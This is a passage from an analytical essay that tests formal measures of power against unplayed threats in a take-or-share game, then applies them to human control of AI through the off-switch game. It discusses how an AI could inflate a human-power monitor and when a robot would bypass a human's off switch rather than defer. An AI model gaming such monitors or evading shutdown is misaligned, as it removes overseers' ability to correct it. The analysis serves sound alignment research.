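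Looking ahead can cause the measure to miss an unplayed threat. To detect delayed effects, the agent compares what it could do after acting and then waiting with what it could do after only waiting. Suppose A's chance to take the harvest runs out during the wait and the game ends with sharing. Disabling the punishment then doesn't change what the agent could do after the wait, so the penalty is 0.

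### What averaging over rewards hides

When B loses its threat, its actual payoff falls from 2 to 0, but its fixed-policy average stays at 1/2. The average covers random rewards, which are as likely to favor no harvest as half a harvest, so the gains in the first case cancel the losses in the second.

Solving the equilibrium again for each reward function recovers part of the difference, but the credible and empty versions get the same score because they differ only in B's payoff for punishing, which the random rewards replace. Like the preference-sensitivity test, this average therefore reflects what other people could do in B's position, not whether the actual B can deter A.

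Turner and colleagues note that POWER depends on the choice of reward functions, and that being shut down can have the highest POWER if the only goal considered is to be shut down. We can therefore use what we know about B by keeping its rewards random but counting only the cases where it prefers sharing to having A take everything. With A's policy fixed, B's average in the credible version is then the average of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3. In the no-punishment version it is the average of the smaller, 1/3. It is 7/12 in the empty version, so a failed threat no longer scores highest. But B's average in the redundant version is also 2/3, because A shares there too.

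A's attainable utility for its actual payoffs does separate the versions. Disabling B's punishment raises A's attainable utility from 2 to 3 in the credible version and leaves it unchanged in the other two (last column of the table above). Because this measure doesn't average over goals, we have to know what A wants to use it. It also measures how much A loses from the threat, which is 1, rather than how much B gains, which is 2.

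## Do counts of options and attainable goals register it?

Calculating attainable utility requires a number for how good each outcome is. A simpler way to measure power is to count the outcomes an agent can bring about, or the goals it could reach if it tried. These counts differ mainly in what they assume about the other players.

The simplest measure counts how many of the game's three endings B could bring about, holding A's equilibrium policy fixed. The count is two in the empty version, where A takes and B can then accept or punish, and one in each of the other three versions. B's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of this count, so both measures are highest in the version where B's threat fails.

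### Penalties for closing off outcomes

An agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room can never again reach a situation in which the vase is whole. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed penalising AI agents for cutting off situations in this way. They define the reachability of situation *y* from situation *x* as

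*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γᴺ],

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. If γ is 1, reachability is the agent's best chance of ever getting to *y*. The penalty for being in situation *s* instead of a baseline situation *s*′ is the average loss of reachability over all *n* situations:

(1/*n*) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0).

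The baseline is the situation the agent would be in if it had done nothing in the last step. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline, so they penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

Suppose A is an AI that can disable B's punishment, and we count only the three endings, without discounting. In the credible version, A can reach sharing and punished taking. After disabling the punishment, it can reach sharing and unpunished taking. It has lost one of the three endings, so the penalty is 1/3, and the ending it gained doesn't count. The penalty is also 1/3 in the redundant version and 0 in the empty one. Attainable utility preservation gave the same pattern because the two measures are related. Krakovna and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, their measure is the special case of attainable utility preservation with one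 reward function per situation, worth 1 in that situation and 0 elsewhere.

The AI incurs this penalty because it can no longer get itself sued, not because B loses half the harvest.

Attainable utility preservation can miss a disabled threat if A's chance to take runs out while the agent waits to see the delayed effects of its action. Krakovna and colleagues' method helps with this problem because it compares the two situations at every later step instead of at a single one, giving less weight to later steps. If A could take now but not one step later, only the first comparison shows a difference. With a discount factor of 0.9, that comparison has a weight of 0.1, so the penalty is 1/30 instead of 0.

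Other people are part of the environment in this model. In one test, a dish moves along a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. When the baseline was the starting situation, the agent took the dish off the belt, because an eaten dish can't be restored. Using inaction as the baseline removed this incentive, since the person would have eaten the dish if the agent had done nothing. But the person follows a fixed rule that doesn't consider how the agent would respond.

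We could apply the same formula to B and let A adjust. If B loses its punishment in the credible version, A switches to taking, and B can no longer reach sharing. B's loss of reachability is then 1/3. The plain count of endings B can reach would not show this loss, because it stays at one. But the loss is also 1/3 in the empty version, where B loses only the option of a lawsuit it would never bring.

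### Power in a decision tree

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defines power for an agent whose goals we don't know. The agent faces a tree whose forks are either its own choices or chance events. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent's power depends on which lotteries it can choose from. On his strictest definitions, one position gives more power than another only if its set of lotteries contains the other's. On looser ones, it is enough that its set would contain the other's if we swapped some outcomes.

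If we treat A's equilibrium move as a chance event, the only lottery available to B in the credible version is sharing for certain. In the empty version, B can choose accepted taking, punished taking or any mixture of the two. Neither set contains the other, so the strict definitions don't rank the two positions. A looser definition that allows us to swap sharing with accepted taking assigns B more power in the empty version, because the credible version's set then fits inside the empty version's.

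This ranking makes sense for an agent whose goals are unknown and whose opponent never changes its behaviour. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Two are available in the empty version and only one in the credible version, but B's actual favourite is sharing.

Tarsney also proves that, without more information about what agents tend to want, no complete ranking of positions can predict which ones they will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, you can eliminate any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2. In the second, you can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. If you dislike one outcome and are equally happy with the other two, you would choose the first position, because it gets you a good outcome for certain and the second does so only 4/5 of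 the time. If you like only one outcome, you would choose the second position, because it gets you that outcome 3/5 of the time instead of half.

Tarsney's definition holds other people's dispositions fixed. In his example, a group of friends all want mushrooms and green peppers on their pizza, but each is so meek that they would accept anything another suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power, "given the actual dispositions of everyone else in the room". Whether the definition registers an unplayed threat depends on what counts as a disposition. If A is disposed to share regardless of what B plans, B can get only one outcome. If A is disposed to share with people who would punish and to take from people who wouldn't, B can get either outcome by changing whether it plans to punish, as long as A can see the change.

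### What a player can force

We can avoid assumptions about A by asking what B could guarantee no matter what A did. Game theorists record this with an effectivity function, which Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced in 1982 to study voting in committees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) describes it as listing, for each player or group of players, the sets of outcomes to which they can confine the result.

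Logicians have built formal languages for such claims. In the coalition logic of *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002), the formula [C]φ means that the group C can guarantee that φ is true. Alternating-time temporal logic adds time, so a formula can also mean that a group can keep something true forever or make it true eventually.

These guarantees are demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the early European Economic Community, where France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 votes to pass. No country could pass or block such a proposal alone, so all six had the same individual power on this definition. Yet Luxembourg's vote could never change the result on these proposals, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes,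 so their votes in favor could never total 11.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) works out the players' powers in a tree with the same shape as the take-or-share game. The first player can force one outcome, or limit the result to the other two and let the second player choose. In our game, A can force sharing, or take and let B choose whether to accept or punish.

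By planning to punish, B can limit the result to sharing or punished taking, but can't force sharing, since A is free to take. In the no-punishment version, B can't rule out anything. An effectivity function therefore reflects B's ability to punish even when B never uses it, unlike the fixed-policy counts. But the function is the same in the credible, empty and redundant versions, because it depends only on the rules. It also leaves out B's main benefit from the threat, which is that A shares.

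These models specify preferences separately, and adding B's payoffs gives a more informative number. In the credible version, B can guarantee itself at least 1 by planning to punish, because it gets 1 if A takes and 2 if A shares. In the empty version, it can guarantee only 0. The guaranteed payoff therefore distinguishes a threat B would carry out from one it wouldn't. However, it is also 1 in the redundant version, and in the credible version it is only half of what B actually gets. B gets the other half because A wants to avoid punishment, and the guaranteed payoff excludes this because it must hold whatever A does.

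### Goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that AI systems should aim to preserve and increase people's power. They wanted a measure based on people's ability to reach goals, and developed it further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The AI system, which they call the robot, estimates how likely a person would be to reach each of a wide range of goals if they pursued it, without trying to work out what anyone wants.

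A goal *g* is a set of situations in which the person would have what they want. The goal-attainment capability *C*(*s*, *g*) is 1 if situation *s* is already in that set. It is 0 if the game has ended anywhere else. Otherwise,

*C*(*s*, *g*) = γ E[*C*(*s*′, *g*)],

where *s*′ is the next situation and γ is slightly below 1, so that goals reached later count for less. The average assumes that the person pursues *g* and that everyone else follows given policies. The person's individual power is

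*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ,

where the sum covers all the goals and ζ is a number above 1. If the person can choose among *k* goals and be sure of reaching the chosen one, their power is log₂ *k* bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive the second formula from axioms, one of which ranks reliable control above a gamble. With their recommended ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each deciding between a different pair of outcomes, makes each of four goals reachable with probability 1/2. The squared probabilities sum to 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so the power is 0 bits.

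Here the goals are the three endings of the take-or-share game, and we ignore the discount. In the credible version, A shares, so B is certain to reach the sharing goal and can't reach the others, which makes B's power log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In the empty version, B can reach either accepted or punished taking, so its power is 1 bit. In the redundant and no-punishment versions, B's power is 0 bits.

This repeats the ranking that empowerment gave, but the two measures treat a partly successful threat differently. If A takes with probability *t*, B's empowerment is *t* bits. Its individual power in any version with a punishment is

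log₂[(1 − *t*)² + 2*t*²].

B's score is 0 bits when A always shares, falls to about −0.58 when A takes a third of the time, and doesn't return to 0 until A takes two-thirds of the time. Unpredictability in A's choice counts against B, so a threat that always works scores higher than one that usually works.

If A is another person rather than the robot, Heitzig and Potham also average over A's possible goals. If each ending is equally likely to be A's goal, A shares a third of the time and takes otherwise, so B's power is 0 bits in every version with a punishment and about −0.85 bits without one. B's ability to punish now raises B's score, by the same amount whether the threat is credible, empty or redundant. Heitzig and Potham say they have not studied people's influence over one another's power, and that doing so would require some game theory.

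### Responding to the robot's past

Heitzig and Potham do not assume that people play a best response to the robot's policy, because people can't observe it. People in the model respond to what the robot has done, which is part of the current situation. In the 2025 version, they give a further reason. If the model of human behaviour doesn't depend on the robot's policy, the robot can calculate people's behaviour and then its own policy, without choosing among several equilibria.

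Both reasons are good, but they create a problem for unplayed threats. A threat is part of a policy, and if it works, the robot's past contains no punishments for people to respond to. Writing people's fear of punishment directly into the model of their behaviour wouldn't solve this, because that fear would stay the same if the robot's policy changed, so the modeller couldn't use the model to measure how much power the policy gave the robot.

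The 2025 version has a partial solution. It assumes that people plan for the worst thing the robot could do without breaking its commitments. Suppose the robot is in B's position and a person is in A's. The robot would accept if A took the harvest, but it hasn't promised to. If A's goal is to keep the whole harvest, A expects to fail either way, so A chooses at random and reaches the goal half the time. A can reach the sharing goal for certain and can't reach the goal of being punished, so A's power is

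log₂(1² + (1/2)²) ≈ 0.32 bits.

If the robot publicly promises to accept, A takes with confidence when taking is the goal, and A's power rises to 1 bit. This calculation therefore registers a punishment that never happens. But A's power would also be 0.32 bits if the robot secretly intended to punish, so credible and empty threats get the same score. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make promises, not for realism.

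Commitments matter in the model because two otherwise identical situations count as different if the robot has made different commitments in them. To measure B's power in the same way, we can let B publicly bind itself to accept, bind itself to punish, or do neither before A moves, and let A's policy depend on what B has done.

- In the empty version, B can get sharing by binding itself to punish. If it doesn't bind itself, A takes and B can choose between the other two endings. B can therefore reach all three goals, and its power is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.
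- In the credible version, A shares unless B binds itself to accept. B can reach two goals, so its power is 1 bit.
- In the redundant and no-punishment versions, B's commitments don't change what A does, so its power is 0 bits.

A's policy is still fixed here, but it now includes responses to different commitments, which is enough to distinguish the credible version from the redundant one. Oddly, the 1 bit in the credible version comes from B's only additional option, which is to give up its threat.

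### Goals that are either met or missed

Using goals instead of payoffs creates another problem. The threat in the credible version works because B would rather punish than accept once A has taken. By then, B can no longer get half the harvest, so a player whose only goal was sharing would have no reason to prefer punishing.

This affects the result even if we let A adjust to B's goal. Suppose A knows which ending B wants, and B tosses a coin if neither of its options would reach that goal. If B wants sharing, it would punish taking with probability 1/2. A takes only if that probability is below 1/3, so A shares and B reaches its goal. B also reaches its goal if it wants A to take without being punished. If B wants to punish A, A avoids this by sharing. B therefore reaches two goals out of three, which gives it 1 bit of power in the credible and empty versions. In the redundant and no-punishment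 versions it has 0 bits, because A does the same thing whatever B wants.

This recomputed-equilibrium measure registers the threat only because of the coin toss. If a B who wanted sharing would accept after A took, A would take, and B's power in the credible version would fall to 0.

| Version | Endings B can reach | Payoff B can guarantee | Individual power, A's policy fixed | Individual power, B can commit | Individual power, A adjusts to B's goal |
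|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Empty | 2 | 0 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Redundant | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| No-punishment | 1 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

### From goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the amount of information, in bits, that the course of events gives an observer about which goal a person was pursuing. They proved that

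floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

The floor is calculated from individual power and rises with it. Realised influence is the information that the person's actual behaviour carries into the course of events. The proof relies on the idea that if people usually reach their goals, an observer can guess those goals from what they achieve.

Empowerment and goal revelation can differ widely. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant lets the person flip seven switches unrelated to the goals, but blocks the goals. This gives the person 9 bits of empowerment and no goal revelation. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals, which gives about 3.7 bits of empowerment and 2 bits of goal revelation. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore act like the first one, even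 though the person could not reach any goal.

Goal revelation can be misleading too. Suppose a person has two possible goals and reaches the one they pursue 90% of the time. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the controls so that each goal's controls produce the other goal's result, the person never gets what they want, but goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer can still work out which goal the person was pursuing.

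In the credible version, where the threat works, B's empowerment is 0 bits. Nothing in the chain can exceed empowerment, so the other three quantities are also 0, as would be any other measure that lies between the floor and empowerment. In the empty version, if a B who wanted sharing would accept once A had taken, the floor is about 0.33 bits, goal revelation and realised influence are both about 0.92 bits, and empowerment is 1 bit.

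### What a log contains when the threat works

Individual power depends on how people would do at goals they may never have pursued, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that "a log cannot estimate". They therefore proposed a second lower bound on goal revelation, which the operator of an AI system could calculate from records of how people use it. It needs two statistics. One is *P*, the share of interactions in which people reach the goal they are pursuing. The other is *K*, the average number of possible goals that an interaction satisfies, intended or not. With *N* possible goals, *K*/*N* is the success rate we would expect by chance. Writing *q* for *K*/*N*, the bound is

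*P* log₂(*P*/*q*) + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(1 − *q*)).

The measure is 0 when people succeed exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive when they succeed either more or less often than that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using it to check whether people are gradually losing power as they come to rely on AI systems.

Suppose the log covers 300 harvests, and each of the three endings is B's goal in 100 of them. A doesn't know B's goal. Each harvest satisfies exactly one possible goal, so the chance rate is 1/3.

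| Version | What the log contains | B's success rate | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | A shares 300 times | 1/3 | 0 bits |
| Empty | A takes 300 times; B accepts 200 times and punishes 100 times | 2/3 | 0.33 bits |
| Redundant | A shares 300 times | 1/3 | 0 bits |
| No-punishment | A takes 300 times; B accepts 300 times | 1/3 | 0 bits |

If B loses its ability to punish, the credible version becomes the no-punishment version. A stops sharing and takes every harvest, but the monitor stays at 0 bits, so an operator relying on it would not detect B's loss of power.

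In practice, everyone in B's position may want half the harvest. B's success rate would then be 100% while the threat worked and 0% after it disappeared. The drop would reveal that something had gone wrong, but only after the harvests were gone. The bound would no longer be valid, because it assumes that all goals are equally common. If we used it anyway, it would give 1.58 bits in both the credible and redundant versions, so it couldn't distinguish B's power from luck.

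Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training an AI system to raise its score on the monitor, because that would corrupt the measurement. If the three goals are equally common, a system could raise its score from 0 to 0.33 bits by making lawsuits too painful for B, which is also how it could raise B's empowerment.

A log can still contain some evidence of a threat if A occasionally takes by mistake. If A did so in one harvest out of a hundred, about three of the 300 entries would record how B responded. The monitor averages over all 300, so those entries hardly affect its result. An analyst looking for the threat would have to examine them separately, and would still need to find out whether A would have shared without the threat.

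## What must a measure include to register an unplayed threat?

Most of the AI measures so far either miss B's threat or rank it below a threat that fails. Fixed-policy measures of B's power, such as empowerment, reflect the players' payoffs only through A's behaviour, and when a threat works, A behaves in a way that leaves B with nothing to do. To avoid these failures, a measure of B's power must do five things:

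1. It must vary B's whole strategy, including the response to taking. In the credible version A shares and the game ends, so B has no action to vary.
2. It must let A respond, and A must know what has changed. If B secretly decided to accept, A would go on sharing.
3. It must use what the players want, or else state that B can bind itself. The credible, empty and redundant versions have the same rules, so a measure based only on the rules can't separate them.
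4. It must compare B's position with a stated baseline. B gets 2 in both the credible and redundant versions, and only a comparison with a game without the punishment shows that the threat matters in one and not the other.
5. It must say which equilibrium it assumes, and what the players believe about positions they never reach. If the empty version repeats without end, A may share every year or take every year, and the payoffs don't settle which.

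Counting B's strategies isn't enough to register its threat. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood reject the number of available strategies as a measure of an agent's capabilities, partly because a player can force an opponent to back down by giving up some of its own options. B would do this in the empty version if it gave up the option to accept. They instead measure how close a player comes to the best response to the others' strategies. This suits their aim of measuring competence, but in equilibrium every player is already responding as well as it can, so B would get the highest score in all four versions.

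The removal test meets all five requirements if we specify subgame-perfect equilibrium and assume that both players know the payoffs. But its result is in units of B's payoff, which are hard to compare with anyone else's. A measure in bits would avoid that problem.

### Empowerment over strategies

Ordinary empowerment measures how much information B's actions carry to the ending while A's policy stays fixed. Suppose instead that B announces a strategy before A moves, that something holds B to it, and that A then chooses its best response. If σ is the strategy B announces and *E* is the ending, B's empowerment over strategies is

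max *I*(σ; *E*),

where the maximum is over all the probabilities with which B might choose each strategy.

| Version | If B announces "accept" | If B announces "punish" | Empowerment over strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | A takes, B accepts | A shares | 1 bit |
| Empty | A takes, B accepts | A shares | 1 bit |
| Redundant | A shares | A shares | 0 bits |
| No-punishment | A takes, B accepts | not possible | 0 bits |

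In the credible version, someone who saw only the ending could tell which strategy B had announced, so the ending carries 1 bit. In the redundant version A shares either way, so the ending carries nothing. A threat that works no longer scores below one that fails. (The table assumes that B announces a definite plan. If B could also announce a chance of punishing too small to deter A, the score in the credible and empty versions could approach 1.1 bits.)

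The empty version scores 1 bit because we assumed that B can commit itself. If we instead allowed only announcements that B would want to carry out, B could announce only "punish" in the credible version and only "accept" in the empty one. Capacity depends on what B could bring about by choosing differently, so with only one possible announcement, B would score 0 in every version.

B's payoffs separate the versions when we add the punishment and the means of commitment one at a time.

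| Version | B can't punish | B can punish | B can punish and can bind itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Redundant | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the credible version, B gains 2 from being able to punish and nothing more from being able to bind itself. In the empty version, being able to punish gains B nothing until it can also bind itself, so the 1 bit measures power that B could acquire with a bet or a contract.

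Empowerment over strategies also counts things B would never want to do. Suppose B can sue A even after A shares, which would leave A with nothing. In the redundant version, B could then announce that it will sue if A shares and accept if A takes, and A would take. B could also announce that it will sue in either case, which adds a lawsuit as a third possible ending. B's score rises from 0 to log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits), although B wants A to share and A would do so without any announcement.

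### Changing the game before or after the players choose

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, developed a general method for working out the effects of changing a game. They start with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, that shows events such as moves, payoffs and chance occurrences. They then add a second layer for whatever governs each event, such as the rule a player follows when making a move. They call these models causal games. A structural causal game also represents hidden sources of randomness, so researchers can use it to ask what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different.

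In the causal diagram of the take-or-share game, arrows run from B's payoffs to B's rule for responding, from B's rule to A's rule, and from A's rule to A's move. B's threat influences A's move along this path, which doesn't pass through any move by B. Herbert Simon's difficulty was that no event corresponds to B's readiness to punish. A causal game represents that readiness separately in the diagram, as B's rule.

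The arrows depend on the kind of equilibrium. Under Nash equilibrium, an arrow also runs from A's rule back to B's, because B can plan any response to taking if A is certain to share. The empty threat can therefore be part of a Nash equilibrium. Under subgame perfection, B's response to taking must be the best one whether or not A takes, so there is no arrow back to B's rule.

The diagrams can also show subgames that don't appear in a tree. Suppose B can't tell whether A is rich or poor, and A's wealth doesn't affect B's payoffs. B's decision is then not a subgame of the tree, so subgame perfection can't rule out an empty threat. In the diagram, B's decision is a subgame because B can see everything relevant to the decision. If A's wealth did matter to B, we would need to specify B's beliefs about it. Hammond and colleagues leave the standard equilibrium concepts for such cases to future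 work.

An analyst can change one of these models before or after the players choose their policies. If the change comes before, the analyst solves the altered game, so the players adapt to the change. If it comes after, the analyst solves the original game and then alters the result. The players then keep their policies even if, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out, those policies are no longer rational. The two cases differ in whether the players know about the change when they choose, not in the order of moves.

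If B's rule changes from "punish" to "accept", recomputed-equilibrium measures apply the change before the players choose, so A takes. Fixed-policy measures apply it after the players choose, so A keeps sharing.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extended the method to changes that only some players can see. In one of their examples, a leader gets 2 in the game's only equilibrium. If it visibly commits itself to a move that it would otherwise never make, the follower changes its own move and the leader gets 3. If it makes the same commitment in secret, the follower doesn't react and the leader gets 1. (The paper gives 2 for the secret commitment, but its payoffs imply 1.)

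To apply this idea to empowerment over strategies, suppose A sees B's announcement with probability *r* and otherwise makes its usual equilibrium move. In the credible version, B's score is 1 bit when *r* is 1, about 0.32 bits when *r* is 1/2, and 0 when *r* is 0. The fixed-policy score of 0 is therefore the score when A never learns of a change in B's plan. In the empty version, the score is 1 bit for every *r*, even though B gets half the harvest if A sees the announcement "punish" and a lawsuit that leaves it with −1 if A doesn't.

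Hammond and colleagues' main worked example contains an unplayed threat, although they don't describe it that way. They model two British home insurers, using market data from 2013 to 2018. A policy costs an insurer £206 to provide and is worth £296 to a customer. Switching insurer costs a customer £38 in time and trouble, and 28% of customers never switch. In equilibrium, each insurer offers new customers a price of £206 and charges existing ones £244, the most it can charge without losing those willing to switch. In one such equilibrium, nobody switches. If nobody could switch, an insurer could charge the full £296, so the threat to leave saves each customer £52, including those who would never switch.

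The regulator expected customers to benefit from its proposal to ban insurers from charging new customers less than existing ones. When Hammond and colleagues added the ban and solved the model again, one insurer charged all its customers £288 and the other charged £250, and the average customer's gain from having insurance fell from £52 to about £23. Under a single price, the insurers earned more by charging a higher price to customers who wouldn't leave than by competing for those who would. When Hammond and colleagues also removed the cost of switching, the price fell to £224 and the gain rose to £72. They describe the model as highly simplified, but it shows that letting the other players respond can reverse the predicted effect of a change.

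### The measures compared

The table below gathers the results for the take-or-share game. A dash means that there is no punishment to remove or disable.

| Measure | Credible | Empty | Redundant | No-punishment | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measures of B** | | | | | |
| Chance that B is decisive if A tosses a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | threats that work, fail or make no difference |
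| Empowerment, A's policy fixed | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | a working threat and no threat |
| Effective empowerment | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | all four versions |
| Average attainable utility, A's policy fixed | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | a working threat and no threat |
| Average attainable utility, equilibrium solved again | 7/12 | 7/12 | 1/2 | 1/2 | a working threat and an empty one |
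| Number of endings B can reach, A's policy fixed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | a working threat and no threat |
| Payoff B can guarantee | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a working threat and a redundant one |
| Individual power, A's policy fixed | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | a working threat and no threat |
| Individual power, A adjusts to B's goal | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | a working threat and an empty one |
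| Individual power, B can commit | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | power B has and power it could acquire |
| Monitor based on success rates in a log | 0 bits | 0.33 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | a working threat and no threat |
| Empowerment over strategies | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | power B has and power it could acquire |
| Preference-sensitivity test | yes | yes | no | no | a working threat and an empty one |
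| Görlach and Motz, 2024 formula | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 | nothing here, but can't score the redundant version |
| Removal test: B's loss | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | nothing here |
| **Measures of A** | | | | | |
| Empowerment, with four uses for grain | 2.3 bits | 3 bits | 2.3 bits | 3 bits | a working threat and a redundant one |
| Attainable utility penalty for disabling the punishment | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | – | a working threat and a redundant one |
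| Reachability penalty for disabling the punishment | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | – | a working threat and a redundant one |
| A's gain in actual payoff from disabling the punishment | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | nothing here |

Only the removal test and A's gain from disabling the punishment single out the credible version and also give a result for the redundant one. Both depend on A's and B's actual preferences. A's gain can hold B's strategy fixed because that strategy already includes the punishment. A measure therefore needs to let the other player respond only when it measures the power of B, who holds the threat.

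### What recomputing the equilibrium costs

Solving a game again takes far more computation than holding policies fixed. Mishra and colleagues give a procedure for calculating the effects of changes that only some players can see, but say that it is intractable in general. It is practical only with few players, few actions and a simple enough diagram. The number of possible strategies also grows quickly. Three players with three actions each can produce 27 combinations of actions. But if each player's plan specifies a response to each of the nine combinations of the other two players' actions, each player has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible plans, and there are about 7.6 trillion combinations of plans.

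A game may also have many equilibria, so Hammond and colleagues give an answer for each equilibrium instead of a single number. In the insurance model before the ban, the share of customers who switch can be 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%. If all four equilibria are equally likely, the average is 36%, which doesn't occur in any of them. Averaging a player's power across equilibria could mislead in the same way.

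Commitment can increase the number of equilibria. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) studies players who use blockchain programs to carry out announced responses automatically. It shows that when both players in a two-player game can do this, an outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what it could have guaranteed itself without the program. In the credible version, A can guarantee itself 2 and B can guarantee itself 1, so only sharing qualifies. In the empty version, B can guarantee itself only 0, so both sharing and unpunished taking qualify. With more than two players, nearly every outcome can be an equilibrium. Programs that make threats believable can therefore make it harder to say who has power over whom.

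The analyst also needs to know what players would do in positions for which there may be no data. In the credible version, the value of B's threat depends on whether B's payoff from punishing is above or below 0, and B never punishes. If our best estimate of this payoff is 0.2, but it could easily be half a point higher or lower, the removal test could give either 2 or 0. We can calculate a fixed-policy measure from A's observed behaviour, without this estimate.

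Testing people one at a time still misses duplicate threats. If C would also sue, B's empowerment over strategies is 0 bits. Testing groups solves this, but ten people who might each sue form 1,023 possible groups, and each group requires solving the game again.

### The case for holding policies fixed

Fixed-policy measures are easier to calculate and don't require a theory of what other people want or how they reason. A wrong theory can be worse than none. Suppose A takes every harvest out of habit and pays no attention to B. A recomputed-equilibrium measure based on the assumption that A is rational would value B's threat at 2. But the threat has no effect on A, and the most B can get is 1, by suing each time. A fixed-policy measure based on A's actual behaviour would correctly show that B can choose only between accepting and punishing. Such mistakes are a risk in practice, as Morgan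 and Kobayashi found when their data on sanctions did not support a standard bargaining model.

It is also right to treat a policy as fixed when other people can't find out that it has changed, as with the robot's hidden policy in Heitzig and Potham's model. One of their axioms says that a person's ability to reach a goal may depend only on how likely each course of events is, given everyone's policies. If A's policy is fixed at sharing, B's plan for what to do if A takes can't affect these probabilities, so the axiom excludes B's threat.

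These are good reasons to use fixed-policy measures to predict what a player could do next if nobody else changed course, but they don't justify reading a score of 0 as a lack of power. An analyst who can't solve the game can still calculate B's empowerment after A takes, then find out by other means whether B would punish.

### Testing the response directly

One way to find out is to force the deviation, as economists did when they made a pricing program cut its price. This doesn't require knowing B's payoffs or solving for an equilibrium. In the original game, A shares if the chance of punishment is above 1/3. Suppose we force A to take in three independent tests. If B's chance of punishing were 1/3 or lower, the probability of B punishing all three times would be at most 1/27. Three punishments would therefore be fairly good evidence that B punishes often enough to deter A.

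Computer programs are well suited to such tests because an experimenter can restore a program to the same state before each test, so it doesn't learn from earlier ones. People remember earlier tests and may respond differently if they know they are being tested. Some deviations, such as an invasion, are also too dangerous to stage.

Laboratory experimenters can also use the strategy method, which Gudmundsson and Hougaard trace to work by Selten in 1967. Each participant writes down a response to every move the other player could make, and the experimenter carries out the one that applies. This provides data on positions that play never reaches, though participants may think more carefully when writing a full plan than they would in the moment. The experimenter also has to hide B's plan from A, because a binding plan that A could see would be a commitment device and would make the threat in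 the empty version work.

Neither method shows whether the threat affects A. To find out, the experimenter must still remove B's ability to punish and tell A that it is gone. Doing both avoids having to solve the game, but it covers only the responses the experimenter thought to test.

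## What does this mean for human power over AI systems?

An operator who can switch off an AI system may have power over it without pressing the switch. The take-or-share game fits this case because the AI acts and a person can respond. AI researchers have also built a game about off switches, but the switch works differently in it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means telling the human its plan and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows what that is.

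Suppose the robot estimates that its plan is worth 2 to the human with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 on average. If the robot defers, the human allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the plan could be either good or bad.

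If we remove the switch, the robot acts at once and the human gets 1 instead of 1.6, so the switch is worth 0.6. The human's power comes from being ready to stop bad plans and allow good ones. If the human allowed plans at random with probability *p*, deferring would be worth only *p*, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot has no incentive to defer if it models the human as a random part of the environment. The switch's effectiveness therefore depends on which plans the human would stop, and a count of how often someone presses it leaves that out.

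But the switch in this game is not an unplayed threat. The human presses it a fifth of the time, and the robot loses nothing when that happens because it shares the human's goal.

### Humans who make mistakes or know less

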